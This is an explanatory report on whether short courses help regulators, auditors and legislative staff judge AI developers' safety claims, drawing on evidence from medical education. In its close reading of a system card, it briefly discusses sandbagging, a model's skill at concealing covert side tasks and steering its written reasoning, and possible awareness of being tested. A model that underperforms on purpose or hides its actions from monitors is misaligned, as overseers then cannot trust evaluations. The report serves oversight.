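# Do short training programmes improve expert oversight of AI systems?

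## What overseers have to judge, and how the effect of training is measured

AI oversight means deciding whether to trust what a developer says about an AI system. Overseers are regulators, auditors, legislators and the staff who read for them. They judge systems they did not build, and many of them come from law, economics or public administration. The usual remedy for gaps in their knowledge of machine learning is a briefing or a short course. Some officials already take such courses, but little direct evidence shows whether they judge better afterwards. Most evidence about the likely effect on AI oversight therefore has to come from medicine, law and public administration, where researchers have tested the training of working professionals for decades.

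Short training means anything from a one-hour briefing to a course of about three weeks, for people already in their jobs. The best-studied similar programmes are continuing medical education (CME) and continuing legal education (CLE). Physicians take CME after they qualify, often to keep their licence. CLE is the equivalent for practising lawyers, and professional bodies usually count it in hours attended.

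### Three jobs, three decisions

A regulator receives a filing and accepts it, asks for more, or challenges it. The regulator can err by passing a weak claim or delaying a sound one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 names two of the regimes the company has to satisfy, which are California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the Code of Practice under the European Union's AI Act.

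Auditors give opinions that other people rely on. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that outside auditors verify the safety and security claims of the leading developers, with deep access to non-public information, including model internals, governance records and interviews with staff. They grade audits on four assurance levels. The lowest corresponds to the best current practice, and the upper two are not yet feasible. An auditor therefore has to judge both the claim and how much confidence the access allowed. Brundage and colleagues also warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing the model and the software around it.

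Legislators write or vote on the rules that decide which developers must make claims and who checks those claims, and they seldom judge a single system. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, while California's act sets its threshold at 10^26. A legislator voting on such a threshold needs some idea of which models fall between the two.

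All three kinds of overseer have to judge AI safety claims, which are developers' statements, with evidence, that a system's risk is below some level or that a safeguard works. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) separates the descriptive part of these claims from the normative part. "The model scored 58% on a virology test" is descriptive, "the model is safe enough to release" is normative, and an overseer has to examine the step from the first to the second. Some developers set out that step in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

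### One claim, read closely

Anthropic's card of 1 September 2026 is a good example because it is long and fairly candid. Its two product names refer to one model with two sets of safeguards, and a successor appeared on 9 November. Anthropic claims in the card that the model does not cross a threshold called CB-2. A model crosses CB-2 if a well-resourced team developing a new chemical or biological weapon could use it in place of one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit. Google DeepMind (2025) calls its own thresholds critical capability levels.

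The evidence on whether the model is below the threshold is mixed. On a test of designing RNA sequences, the model scored above the 75th percentile of 57 skilled human participants, and one of its runs beat the best of them at prediction. It also passed Anthropic's benchmark on a second test, which involved predicting whether altered virus shells would assemble. In a 16-hour exercise, biologists without specialist knowledge worked with the model on a crop disease, and graders could not reliably tell their plans from those of specialists. Anthropic nevertheless concludes that the model is below the threshold, mainly because expert testers found that it rarely had new ideas, judged strategy poorly, misreported some of the literature and gave confident figures that turned out to be guesses. The conclusion is therefore a judgement about the model's weaknesses, made after it had passed several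 numerical benchmarks. A competent reader would ask six questions about that judgement.

1. Did the testers try hard enough to draw the ability out? Specialists call this elicitation, and weak elicitation errs in one direction only, since it makes a model look less dangerous than it is. Anthropic's expert testers mostly used an earlier "helpful-only" version, one without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Even so, it occasionally refused or underperformed. Anthropic suspects that the weaknesses were more pronounced in this version than in the released one, and says that this modestly lowers its confidence. Better prompting and better software around the model repaired some of the failures, but the shortage of new ideas remained.

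2. What did the tests leave out? CB-2 covers the whole path from design to dissemination, whereas the automated tests cover short pieces of the design work, and the 16-hour exercise was a defensive problem in agriculture. For a separate threshold, on AI that speeds up AI research, Anthropic did not run its automated tasks at all, because recent models had already beaten the best human scores on many of them. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that such capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

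3. Could the model have behaved differently because it recognised a test? Deliberate underperformance goes by the name of sandbagging. Anthropic's monitoring found no instance of it. The company also reports, however, that this model is among the most capable it has tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning and at finishing covert side tasks undetected. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, one listed limitation is that models' awareness of being under evaluation may be more common than the company believes. A reader should ask what evidence there is beyond the fact that nobody caught the model at it.

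4. How large is the statistical uncertainty? The model had eight attempts at each automated biology task. Eight is few: if a model fails at something eight times out of eight, its true success rate could still be as high as 31%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. The human ratings are thinner still. On a scale from 0 to 4 for how much the model helped, two chemistry experts found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0.

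5. Who ran the tests, and with what access? Anthropic ran most of them itself. Outside firms contributed some, and the company Dyno Therapeutics graded the RNA test. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) divides what outside testers need into access to the model, information about the model, and time. An evaluator may have plenty of one and hardly any of another, so the phrase "externally tested" settles little.

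6. What result would have led to the opposite conclusion? The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with Anthropic's finding on CB-2 for the successor model but asks "what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold". The line itself can also move. Anthropic revised its definitions of both the novel-weapons and the AI research thresholds between one risk report and the next, so a reader who compares two claims made some months apart has to check that they refer to the same line.

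Overseers can answer these questions well and still disagree. Anthropic's threshold for AI research depends partly on whether AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of the company's progress, and according to the card, it has not. Between August and October 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks investigating this at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR put progress on well-defined tasks at roughly twice the earlier pace and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the speed-up. AI alone would then account for a pace of about 1.8 times the earlier one, just under the threshold. But METR's estimate of the total runs from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic should have declared the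 threshold crossed by November. An overseer could not settle the matter from published documents because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help competitors.

Reviewing a safety argument thoroughly also takes a lot of work. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Six reviewers, all with strong scientific and technical backgrounds, each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or about four person-months in total for a single round. They found that the tests gave moderate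 support to the narrow claim that the model did badly on the test tasks, but only weak support to the more important claim that it lacked the ability in actual use. A three-week course will not equip a legislative aide to do the work of such a team.

Still, some of the best objections in the review required no knowledge of machine learning. DeepMind's argument relied on the premise that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm. As a counterexample, the reviewers cited the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024, when one faulty software update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. They add that if they had been in closer contact with the developer, they could have quickly rejected the case on grounds they discovered very early, and asked for the missing material before going further. A short course might reasonably aim to teach overseers to do this first pass, which means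 knowing which questions to ask, noticing which ones the document leaves unanswered, and deciding when to send it back or call in a specialist.

### From attendance to a correct decision

A course improves oversight only if several things happen in order. People attend and learn something, for example that a test can understate what a model is able to do. They still know it when a relevant filing arrives, perhaps eight months later (retention). They use it on that filing despite a close deadline and no teacher to prompt them (transfer). Finally, they reach the right decision, which can still go wrong if someone asks whether the test brought out the model's full abilities but accepts a poor answer.

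Some of a course's effect is lost at each step between learning and deciding. Suppose, as an illustration, that 80 of 100 participants learn the point, half of those remember it, half of those who remember it apply it, and three quarters of those who apply it decide correctly. That leaves 15 people. Some of them would have decided correctly without the course, so the gain is smaller still. A course can therefore produce excellent scores at the end and change very few decisions.

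Professional evaluators of training use similar scales. Donald Kirkpatrick, an American professor who worked on management training, proposed the best-known one in 1959. It has four levels: reaction (whether participants liked the training), learning, behaviour on the job, and results for the organisation. In 2009, Donald Moore and colleagues extended it to seven levels for continuing medical education (CME): participation, satisfaction, learning, competence, performance, patient health and community health. Competence means that a physician can show the skill in an educational setting, and performance means that the physician uses it with real patients.

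| Step | What it looks like for an overseer | Kirkpatrick | Moore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attendance | Turns up and stays | No level | 1, participation |
| Knowledge | Can explain elicitation, and can find the weak point in a practice document | 2, learning | 3, learning; 4, competence |
| Retention | Can still do so months later | No level | No level |
| Transfer | Raises the question on a real filing | 3, behaviour | 5, performance |
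| Correct decisions | Challenges the weak claim and passes the sound one | 4, results | 6 and 7, patient and community health, as the nearest equivalents |

Neither scheme has a level for retention, so an evaluator can record a success at the learning level on the day the course ends and never test participants again. Both have a level for satisfaction (Kirkpatrick's first, Moore's second), although satisfaction is not a link in the chain. Participants can learn a good deal from a course that felt like hard work, and a fluent speaker who avoids the difficult parts may get the week's best ratings. Participants are also badly placed to report what they failed to learn, since someone who has never heard of sandbagging will not notice that the lecturer left it out. They fill in the satisfaction form before any filing has reached them, so their answers can't show what they will remember or use.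 Very low scores are still somewhat informative, since people may stop coming.

Organisers use opinion forms anyway, because they are cheap. They are common even in medicine, the profession with the longest record of studying its own courses. *Evaluation of Continuing Professional Development for Physicians* (Hosseini, Allen and colleagues, 2023) covers 101 evaluations of physician training published between 2010 and early 2021. Fifty-eight relied on unvalidated surveys, four tested knowledge with multiple-choice questions, and 19 looked at medical records, which would show a change in practice. Only nine used Kirkpatrick's levels or a modified form of them.

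For AI oversight, there are almost no suitable tests of the middle links. The most developed proposal is *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026). Decision-makers would show that they understand the safety argument, the system and the decision itself by reasoning with the material, explaining it, predicting from it, challenging it, and revising their views when the evidence changes. They would also write down what they do not understand and whether that matters. Barrett and colleagues devised tests for each ability but have not yet tried them out, so nobody knows whether people who pass make better decisions.

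The last link is hard to measure because researchers can count correct decisions only where a correct answer exists. Well-informed people still disagree, for example, about Anthropic's research pace. Researchers in other fields have got round this problem by planting errors in documents, so that they know in advance what a good reader should find.

### Two ways of stating an effect

Trials of training mostly report their results in one of two forms. When the outcome is right or wrong, the natural measure is the risk difference, which is the percentage of cases the trained group handled correctly minus the percentage in the untrained group. Suppose 100 trained and 100 untrained officials each read a filing whose testers made only a weak attempt at elicitation. If 52 trained and 40 untrained officials challenge it, the risk difference is 12 percentage points, so the agency has to train about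 eight people to get one more correct challenge. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −2 to +26 points, so even this trial of 200 officials could not rule out that the course had no effect.

The cases have to include sound filings as well as weak ones. Suppose the same course also makes people more suspicious of all filings, so that trained officials wrongly challenge 22% of sound filings and untrained officials only 10%. If half the filings are weak and half are sound, the trained group judges 52% of the weak ones and 78% of the sound ones correctly, an average of 65%. The untrained group judges 40% and 90% correctly, which also averages 65%, so the course has reduced errors on weak filings but added just as many on sound ones.

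When the outcome is a score, researchers use the standardised mean difference, which is the gap between the two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread. If trained officials average 28 out of 40 on a knowledge test, untrained officials average 25, and the standard deviation is 6, the result is 3 ÷ 6 = 0.5. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average trained official then does better than about 69% of the untrained group. This measure lets a reviewer combine trials that used different tests, but it depends on who took part. In a more uniform group, with a standard deviation of 3, the same three-point gain comes out as 1.0, which looks twice as large although people learned just as much. A value of 0.5 on a knowledge test also does not translate into any particular number of better decisions. Estimating the effect on decisions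 requires evidence on the later links.

### Volunteers and control groups

Both measures compare trained people with untrained people, so the results depend on how the two groups were formed. Officials who volunteer for an AI course are probably more interested in the subject than their colleagues, and some will have been reading about it for months. In the earlier example, 52 of the 100 trained officials caught the flaw, compared with 40 of the 100 untrained ones. Suppose the trained officials had volunteered and the untrained ones had ignored the invitation. If 49 of the volunteers would have caught the flaw without the course, the course added only 3 points of the 12-point gap, and the other 9 existed before it began.

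Testing the same people before and after the course does not solve this problem. Scores can rise because participants have seen the questions before, because AI was in the news that month, or because the people who found the course useless left before the second test. Of the 101 evaluations that Hosseini and colleagues collected, 68 used this before-and-after design, 25 tested participants only afterwards, and four were randomised trials.

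Randomisation deals with the problem because participants don't choose whether they are trained first. An agency invites volunteers, then randomly assigns half to train now and half to a waiting list. Interest, prior knowledge and exposure to recent news are then similar in both halves, apart from chance differences that shrink as the groups grow. Researchers should count everyone in the half they were assigned to, including people who dropped out, because otherwise the trained group will again be skewed towards keen participants. Where trained and untrained colleagues share an office, it is safer to randomise whole teams, since trained people may pass on what they learned and so hide part of the effect.

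Even a well-run trial of this kind measures only how much the course helps volunteers. An agency that makes the course compulsory will also train people who did not want to come, and they may not gain as much.

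## The AI training that officials and auditors now receive

Officials can already take many courses on AI. Universities run them for congressional staff, UNESCO (the United Nations agency for education, science and culture) runs one for judges, and governments run them for their own employees. Some introduce the whole field, while others teach people to use a chatbot at work. Very few spend much time on how to assess a developer's claim that a system is safe.

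### Congressional staff

The best-documented programme is the boot camp that Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) holds for people who work in Congress. Twenty-four of them attended from 10 to 12 August 2026. Some handled AI policy, and others dealt with health, energy or appropriations. The timetable in Stanford HAI's *Congressional Boot Camp on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists fifteen main sessions totalling 15.5 hours. One hour went to risk and one to governance, together 13% of the total. Including the evening talks and two laboratory visits lowers the share to about 8%. A generous count would add the sessions on national security, on updating the law and on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), bringing the total to 5.5 of the 15.5 hours, or just over a third. The other ten hours covered human-centred design, data, chips, health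 care, robotics, schools, public services, business, scientific discovery and energy.

That is a reasonable spread of topics for people who will work on laws in all those areas. An aide who handles energy probably needs the hour on electricity demand more than an hour on elicitation. But the hour on risk mainly covered subjects other than frontier models. Its description mentions driverless vehicles, autonomous aircraft, biased inputs, explainability, and how developers decide what level of risk is acceptable. The governance panel was closer to the subject, since one of its speakers had advised the US government's AI Safety Institute in 2024–25, but three speakers and a moderator shared the hour. The timetable has no test and no session in which staffers read a safety claim and look for its weak point. The closest thing to revision is two breakfast discussions, of 15 and 30 minutes, in which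 Stanford staff review the main ideas of the previous days.

Other universities have offered Congress shorter training. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI Boot Camps Offer to Help Congress Navigate New Technology* (2024), specialists from Johns Hopkins University met about 50 staffers in Washington one Friday in July 2024 to discuss government, national security and ethics, and Princeton had held similar sessions that spring.

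The POPVOX Foundation, a non-partisan group made up mostly of former congressional staff, trains one office at a time. Its managing director, Aubrey Wilson, described the method in *Can Congress Use AI?* (Tews, 2026). Wilson thinks large briefings work badly because staff do not like to ask basic questions in front of other offices. In each session, POPVOX explains which tools the House or Senate allows and what a language model is, then shows how several models respond to the same kind of request. Some participants have never used a chatbot. This training in using AI may help an aide draft a letter or simplify a budget document, but it has little bearing on whether the aide can judge a developer's evidence.

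Congress also brings in experts as temporary advisers. *What I Learned Serving as an AI Fellow in the U.S. Congress* (Wagstaff, 2026) describes a year as AI adviser to Senator Mark Kelly. Wagstaff, a computer scientist who had worked for NASA for about two decades, analysed AI bills for the senator and taught his staff to use AI. Such advisers are scarce. Wagstaff counts 36 congressional fellows from the American Association for the Advancement of Science for about 90 openings. Kelly's office has also tried short training, as one of his legislative assistants attended the 2026 boot camp. The fellow could analyse a technical document in detail, while an aide with three days of training might at least recognise when a document needs that analysis.

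### Judges, auditors and civil servants

UNESCO and the University of Oxford launched a free online course for judges and lawyers on 27 April 2026. CCJ Academy's *AI, Justice, and the Rule of Law* (2026) says the self-paced course takes about 18 hours, although a notice reproduced in SUFE's *UNESCO and University of Oxford launch a free global course on AI* (2026) gives 12. eucrim's *Course on AI, Justice, and the Rule of Law* (2026) lists videos, cross-country case comparisons, practical exercises and scenario discussions. In Oxford Faculty of Law's *Faculty of Law co-creates new online course on AI*, Ignacio Cofone, one of the two academic directors, says that the six modules teach no coding and concentrate on decisions judges must make, such as whether to admit AI-generated evidence and how far to rely on a decision-support tool. Of all these programmes, this one is closest in form to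 what an overseer needs, because participants practise deciding how much weight to give a technical product. Overseers assess a different product, though, and a regulator often has only the developer's account of it, whereas a judge usually has two parties who will each attack the other's evidence.

Auditors usually earn credentials by exam. In 2025 ISACA, a professional association for computer system auditors, introduced a certificate called Advanced in AI Audit. Candidates must already hold a recognised auditing qualification and pass a multiple-choice exam on AI governance and risk, AI operations, and auditing tools and techniques. Passing gives some evidence of knowledge, unlike a record of attendance, but it does not measure the effect of a course, since an experienced auditor may pass with little preparation. The exam also covers the AI that ordinary organisations buy and run, and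 a person can pass it without having examined a frontier developer. Brundage and colleagues want a separate accreditation programme for auditors of frontier AI, with several tiers and endorsements for specialities. They also propose a body to oversee the programme, modelled on the one that supervises the auditors of listed American companies, with the power to withdraw accreditation.

Britain's One Big Thing, an annual training scheme that invites every civil servant to work on the same subject, covered AI in 2025. Modern Civil Service's *One Big Thing 'AI for All' is live* (2025) gives the aim as making civil servants "more confident and responsible users of AI", and supports it with a survey finding that only 28% felt confident using AI at work. Like the POPVOX sessions, the training is about participants' own use of AI.

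### What the organisers measured

| Programme | Check at the end | What the organiser reports | Furthest step it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford boot camp | None on the timetable | Applications, attendance, testimonials, later careers | Attendance |
| POPVOX office sessions | None mentioned | The trainer's impressions | Attendance |
| UNESCO and Oxford course | Certificate of completion | No evaluation found | Attendance |
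| ISACA certificate | Exam | Whether each candidate passed | Knowledge, from whatever source |
| One Big Thing, 2024 round | Record of completion | Completions, a survey, case studies | Attendance, plus opinions |

In a Biden-era account of its boot camp's success, Stanford HAI reports a 40% rise in applications, quotes a participant who left with "a more nuanced understanding of AI's potential and risks", and notes that former participants have gone on to the cabinet and to senior posts in science agencies. The careers are the weakest evidence, because a programme that selects ambitious staffers will have successful alumni whether or not it teaches them anything. No test of what participants learned or follow-up of their work has come to light.

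The camp also reaches few people. LegiStorm's *Stanford's AI boot camp continues to welcome congressional staffers* reports 24 participants in 2022, 32 in 2023 and 26 in 2024, with the parties about equally represented. The 2026 camp was no larger than the one in 2022. At that rate Stanford would need about 20 years to train one staffer for each of the 535 members of Congress, even if none of them left.

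According to the Cabinet Office, 161,152 people completed an online masterclass in the 2024 round of One Big Thing, which was on innovation. Its *OBT2024 Evaluation* puts the share at 39.2% of the civil servants in scope. That attendance is impressive, and the evaluators also used a survey and examples that staff submitted. A survey can show whether people enjoyed the course or feel more able, but not whether they are more able. A similar evaluation of the AI round could report whether the 28% confidence figure has risen, but the result would be hard to interpret. A person who learns how often a chatbot invents references may sensibly become less confident, which would be a good result for anybody with oversight duties.

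UNESCO tends to report how many people it has reached. European Training Platform's *United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization (UNESCO)* reports that more than 36,000 judges, prosecutors and lawyers have been trained on freedom of expression and the safety of journalists, through many kinds of activity. The new AI course is only seven months old, so it may be too early to read much into the lack of an evaluation.

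For most of these programmes, the public evidence covers only the first step from attendance to a correct decision. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the courses work, and the organisers may not know either. They could find out, since researchers have already run randomised trials of training for politicians and officials on other subjects, and hospitals have tested whether training helps physicians check AI output. Stanford is particularly well placed to run such a trial. If it has more suitable applicants than places, it could admit them by lottery, then give those admitted and those not admitted the same flawed safety document six months later. With 24 places a year, the result would be imprecise, so Stanford would have to combine several years.

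### What the EU requires

The European Union is the only jurisdiction with a general legal duty to promote AI literacy, and it recently weakened that duty. Article 4 of the AI Act applies to providers, which develop AI systems or have them developed, and to deployers, which use them in their work. From 2 February 2025, both had to do as much as they could to give their staff "a sufficient level of AI literacy". Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the old and new texts, shows that since 27 July 2026 they have instead had to take measures "to support the development of AI literacy". They must still consider what their staff already know, where the system will be used and whom it will affect. A new sentence adds that they need not guarantee any particular level of literacy in any individual.

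The reasons appear in the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Companies and other interested parties had told the legislators that a strict duty did not suit every kind of organisation and added to the burden on smaller firms in particular. The original duty already required little proof. According to Inside Privacy's *European Commission publishes Q&A on AI literacy*, the Commission's guidance was that organisations did not need to issue certificates and could simply keep internal records of training. The Commission warned, however, that only asking staff to read a system's instructions might not be enough.

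Article 4 hardly applies to AI oversight. The Act's definition of a deployer includes public authorities, so a regulator that uses an AI system to sort complaints has to support the AI literacy of staff who work with it, but Article 4 does not apply when the same regulator reads a developer's safety claim. Article 70 of the Act as adopted in 2024 requires national authorities to have enough staff with an in-depth understanding of AI technologies, but it does not prescribe a course or a test.

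An authority would also find it hard to check whether a literacy course had worked. Interface's *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026), a brief from a European think tank, cites a 2024 review of the available scales for measuring AI literacy. The scales were designed for students and the general public, few had gone beyond basic checks of validity, and none had been tested across cultures. Interface therefore advises against certifying AI literacy until a validated measure exists, because certificates could turn the duty into a box-ticking exercise and encourage untested courses. The British government, though, already awards a digital badge to people who complete short industry-made courses in AI skills. Interface does ask for a documented assessment of competence, at least once a year, for people who operate or oversee high-risk systems. They need to recognise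 a malfunction and know when to override the system, which is closer to an overseer's work than anything in Article 4.

### How quickly the content goes out of date

Some of what these courses teach will be wrong within a year or two. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard questions from many academic fields. When Phan and colleagues published it in January 2025, the best model answered 8% correctly. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2. The later model could use tools, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but the increase is far too large for tool use to be the main explanation. An official who learned in early 2025 that AI models fail nearly all expert-level questions, and has heard nothing since, would now badly misjudge what is normal in a developer's filing.

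Law can change even more abruptly. Until late July 2026, a course on the AI Act could correctly teach that most duties for high-risk systems would begin on 2 August. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the Digital Omnibus came into force six days before that date and moved the deadlines to 2027 and 2028. The same law made any slide on the "sufficient level" of literacy obsolete after less than 18 months. Developers' own frameworks are no more stable, since Anthropic redefined two of its risk thresholds between one risk report and the next. The list of chatbots that congressional staff may use can also go out of date. In June 2026, according to Wilson, the House allowed Claude and the Senate did not.

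These examples are all things that changed, so they support only a limited conclusion. The AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations, for instance, dates from 2024 and remains in the Act. UNESCO's earlier course for judges is a fairer sample because all of it can be compared with its successor. It dates from February 2022, nine months before the release of ChatGPT. Its six modules, as IndiaAI lists them, covered digital transformation, the adoption of AI in justice systems, online courts, algorithmic bias, human rights and ethics. Most of those subjects still matter, and what a judge learned in 2022 about how biased data produces biased risk scores still applies. However, UNESCO (2022) expressly left out the effect of AI on substantive law, and a judge who took only that course would have had little preparation for AI-generated evidence, which the 2026 course added.

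The parts that last are mostly questions, such as the six that a competent reader would put to Anthropic's card. An overseer can ask of any filing, from 2023 or 2026, what a test could not have detected, without knowing the latest score. Imperial College London's *From Theory to Practice*, an account of 20 British civil servants who are building AI capability across government, includes similar lessons, such as that a trend observed after an AI system arrives does not show that the system caused it, and that randomised methods should be used where possible.

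Some rules of thumb stay useful for a long time but not indefinitely. For years, comparing a model's score with that of human experts was a good way to judge whether a result was alarming, but the comparison stops being informative once models routinely beat the best people on a test. Anthropic has dropped its automated AI research tasks partly for this reason. A course that teaches the comparison should also teach when to stop using it.

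To judge an answer about whether the testers tried hard enough, an overseer needs some idea of what a serious attempt currently involves. A course therefore has to include current facts as well as questions to ask, but it can keep those facts separate from the rest of the material. Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings should state the assumptions they depend on and lapse automatically when those no longer hold. Course organisers could similarly keep scores, deadlines and definitions on a separate dated sheet, and send it to former participants every few months without teaching the course again.

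## What participants know at the end of a course, and months later

AI courses for officials have produced almost no test results, so the nearest evidence comes from training in evidence-based medicine, which teaches doctors to find published research, judge whether it is sound and apply it to a patient. Like an overseer reading a safety evaluation, a doctor reading a drug trial has to judge how strong a conclusion someone else's data support.

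### Scores on the last day

In *Do short courses in evidence based medicine improve knowledge and skills*, Fritsche, Greenhalgh and colleagues (2002) tested doctors who took a three-day course. They wrote a 15-question test, now known as the Berlin questionnaire, in which most questions require interpretation. *The Merits of a Two-Day Evidence-Based Medicine Course for Surgical Residents* includes an example adapted for surgeons. A trial reports that a drug halves the risk of a fatal heart attack around the time of an operation, with 4 deaths among 4,000 patients who took the drug and 8 among 4,000 who did not. A surgeon would have to treat 1,000 patients to prevent one death, because the drug lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points. An overseer needs the same arithmetic when a developer reports that a safeguard halves the rate of some rare failure.

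The doctors averaged 6.3 points before the course and 9.9 on its last day. Medical students with no training in the subject averaged 4.2, and experts 11.9, so in three days the doctors closed nearly two thirds of their gap to the experts. But the conditions were favourable, since the doctors had chosen to come, there was one tutor for every four participants, and some may have studied at home beforehand. Fritsche and colleagues also had no comparison group of similar doctors who did not attend.

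The usual gain is smaller. Kunz, Wegscheider and colleagues (2010), in *Determinants of knowledge gain in evidence-based medicine short courses*, gave the Berlin questionnaire to 420 learners at 15 centres in Europe and North America. Scores rose by an average of 1.4 points (0.44 standard deviations) from a starting score of 7.5. Administrators and public health professionals, the participants most like regulators, improved less than clinicians. Perhaps the clinicians could connect the exercises with patients they had seen. If so, overseers might do better with exercises based on developers' filings. Administrators may also have had less practice with statistics, which better examples would not fix.

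Syntheses of CME on all subjects give a similar figure. *A Meta-Analysis of Continuing Medical Education Effectiveness* (Mansouri and Lockyer, 2007) combined 31 studies of practising physicians. More than half of the programmes lasted four hours or less. Across the 15 studies that tested knowledge, the correlation between training and test results was 0.22. The standard conversion, 2r ÷ √(1 − r²), gives a standardised mean difference of 0.45, which would put the average trained physician ahead of about 67% of untrained ones. An earlier synthesis by Beaudry, which Mansouri and Lockyer cite, found an effect on knowledge of 0.79.

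Later reviews have not overturned these results. *The Impact of CME on Physician Performance and Patient Health Outcomes* (Cervero and Gaines, 2015) covered eight systematic reviews and concluded that CME works, and that it works better when it is longer, more interactive and spread over several sessions. *Effectiveness of continuing medical education* (2007), a review for the US government, also favoured CME for both acquiring and retaining knowledge, but rated the evidence as low in quality.

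The largest gains come from online courses. In *A controlled trial of the effectiveness of internet continuing medical education*, Casebeer, Engler and colleagues (2008) studied 48 internet activities on subjects from asthma to schizophrenia. At the end of each one, physicians read two short patient descriptions and answered five multiple-choice questions about what to do. Physicians of similar specialty and experience who had not taken the activity answered the same questions by email or fax. Averaged over the 48 activities, participants chose the answer that fitted the evidence about 76% of the time and the others about 56%, a difference of 20 percentage points. Casebeer and colleagues put the standardised mean difference at 0.75.

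That is probably the upper end of what an hour or so of online training can achieve. Participants answered the questions right after reading the material that the organisers had taken the correct answers from, and nobody tested them beforehand. They had also chosen the topic themselves, so some of the 20 points may reflect what they already knew. The research team included staff of Medscape, a company that publishes such courses.

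Casebeer and colleagues also mistakenly describe their result as a 45% higher likelihood of evidence-based choices. The 45% is the proportion of the two groups' combined scores that does not overlap, and it does not directly measure how often a physician chooses correctly. *Evidence-based choices of physicians*, a follow-up on 114 activities, found an effect of 0.82 and repeated the mistake in a stronger claim, a 48% higher likelihood of giving real patients evidence-based care.

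The evidence for written briefings is weaker. *What is the effectiveness of printed educational materials* combined three studies with 438 physicians and reported an effect on knowledge of 0.65, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.21 to 1.51. Printed material might therefore work as well as a course or have no effect, and the results differed sharply across the three studies.

### Why participants' own ratings mislead

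All these figures come from tests. Opinion forms are no substitute, because doctors judge their own ability poorly. *Accuracy of Physician Self-assessment Compared With Observed Measures of Competence* (Davis, Mazmanian and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 17 studies that compared doctors' ratings of themselves with an outside measure, such as an exam, an observed procedure or patients' records. In 13 of the 20 comparisons, the ratings had little or no relation to the outside measure, or an inverse one.

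In one study, 50 Australian general practitioners rated how well they could explain terms used in evidence-based medicine, then explained them to an interviewer who had not seen the ratings. The explanations rarely matched the ratings and never exceeded them. In another, 93 American clinicians injected a model of a knee joint, and the more confident ones tended to perform worse (a correlation of −0.25). Among 67 general practitioners in New Zealand, self-ratings correlated at about 0.2 with scores on a knowledge test, so they accounted for about 4% of the variation in the scores.

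The least skilled doctors were often the least accurate at judging their own ability, and so were the most confident. Rottman, Caddick and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise*, attribute the errors of the least skilled to their lack of knowledge. If an agency asks staff who needs an AI course, the people who need it most may therefore be the least likely to say so.

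Seven of the 20 comparisons showed a positive relation. Physicians who felt more comfortable diagnosing smallpox, for example, were better at it. Many of the studies were small, the smallest with 12 doctors, and Davis and colleagues found flawed statistics in several. They also left out ratings that doctors gave after a course. Their review therefore shows that doctors judge their general competence badly, but it does not show whether they misjudge what a course has just taught them.

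The little research on whether training improves self-assessment suggests that it helps a little. The clinicians who injected the model knee judged their own skill somewhat more accurately after a course, but they remained overconfident. *Does general experience affect self assessment* reports that before a workshop, confidence was not significantly correlated with competence in either of two groups of doctors. Afterwards it was in one group (a correlation of 0.60) but not in the other. Teaching method may also matter. *Effective in-service training design and delivery* (Bluestone, Johnson and colleagues, 2013) summarises a trial with 150 army medics. Students who had sat through lectures judged themselves proficient more often than their instructors did, while students in a more interactive version of the course agreed with their instructors more closely.

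According to Rottman and colleagues, people also underestimate how much they will forget, and they are most overconfident about material that feels easy while they are learning it. A clear, well-delivered briefing can therefore leave officials sure they will remember it.

### The shape of forgetting

Forgetting is usually fast at first and then slows down. The German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus showed this in 1885 by memorising lists of meaningless syllables and timing how long he took to relearn them. Relearning took 58% less time than the original learning after a gap of 20 minutes, 34% less after a day, and 21% less after a month.

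A power curve describes this pattern well:

R(t) = (1 + t)^(−c)

R is retention, the share of the original gain still present after t months, and c sets the speed of forgetting. Another common choice is an exponential curve, R(t) = 2^(−t/h), where h is the half-life, the time it takes to lose half the gain. People lose the same proportion of what is left every month on an exponential curve, but a shrinking proportion on a power curve, where old knowledge therefore fades more slowly than new knowledge.

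Suppose a course raises officials' average test score from 50% to 70%, and half of that 20-point gain is left after six months. For the power curve, c is then ln 2 ÷ ln 7, or about 0.36. The table also includes a straight line, on which people lose the same number of points every month.

| Time since the course | Power curve | Exponential curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last day | 70% | 70% | 70% |
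| 1 month | 66% | 68% | 68% |
| 6 months | 60% | 60% | 60% |
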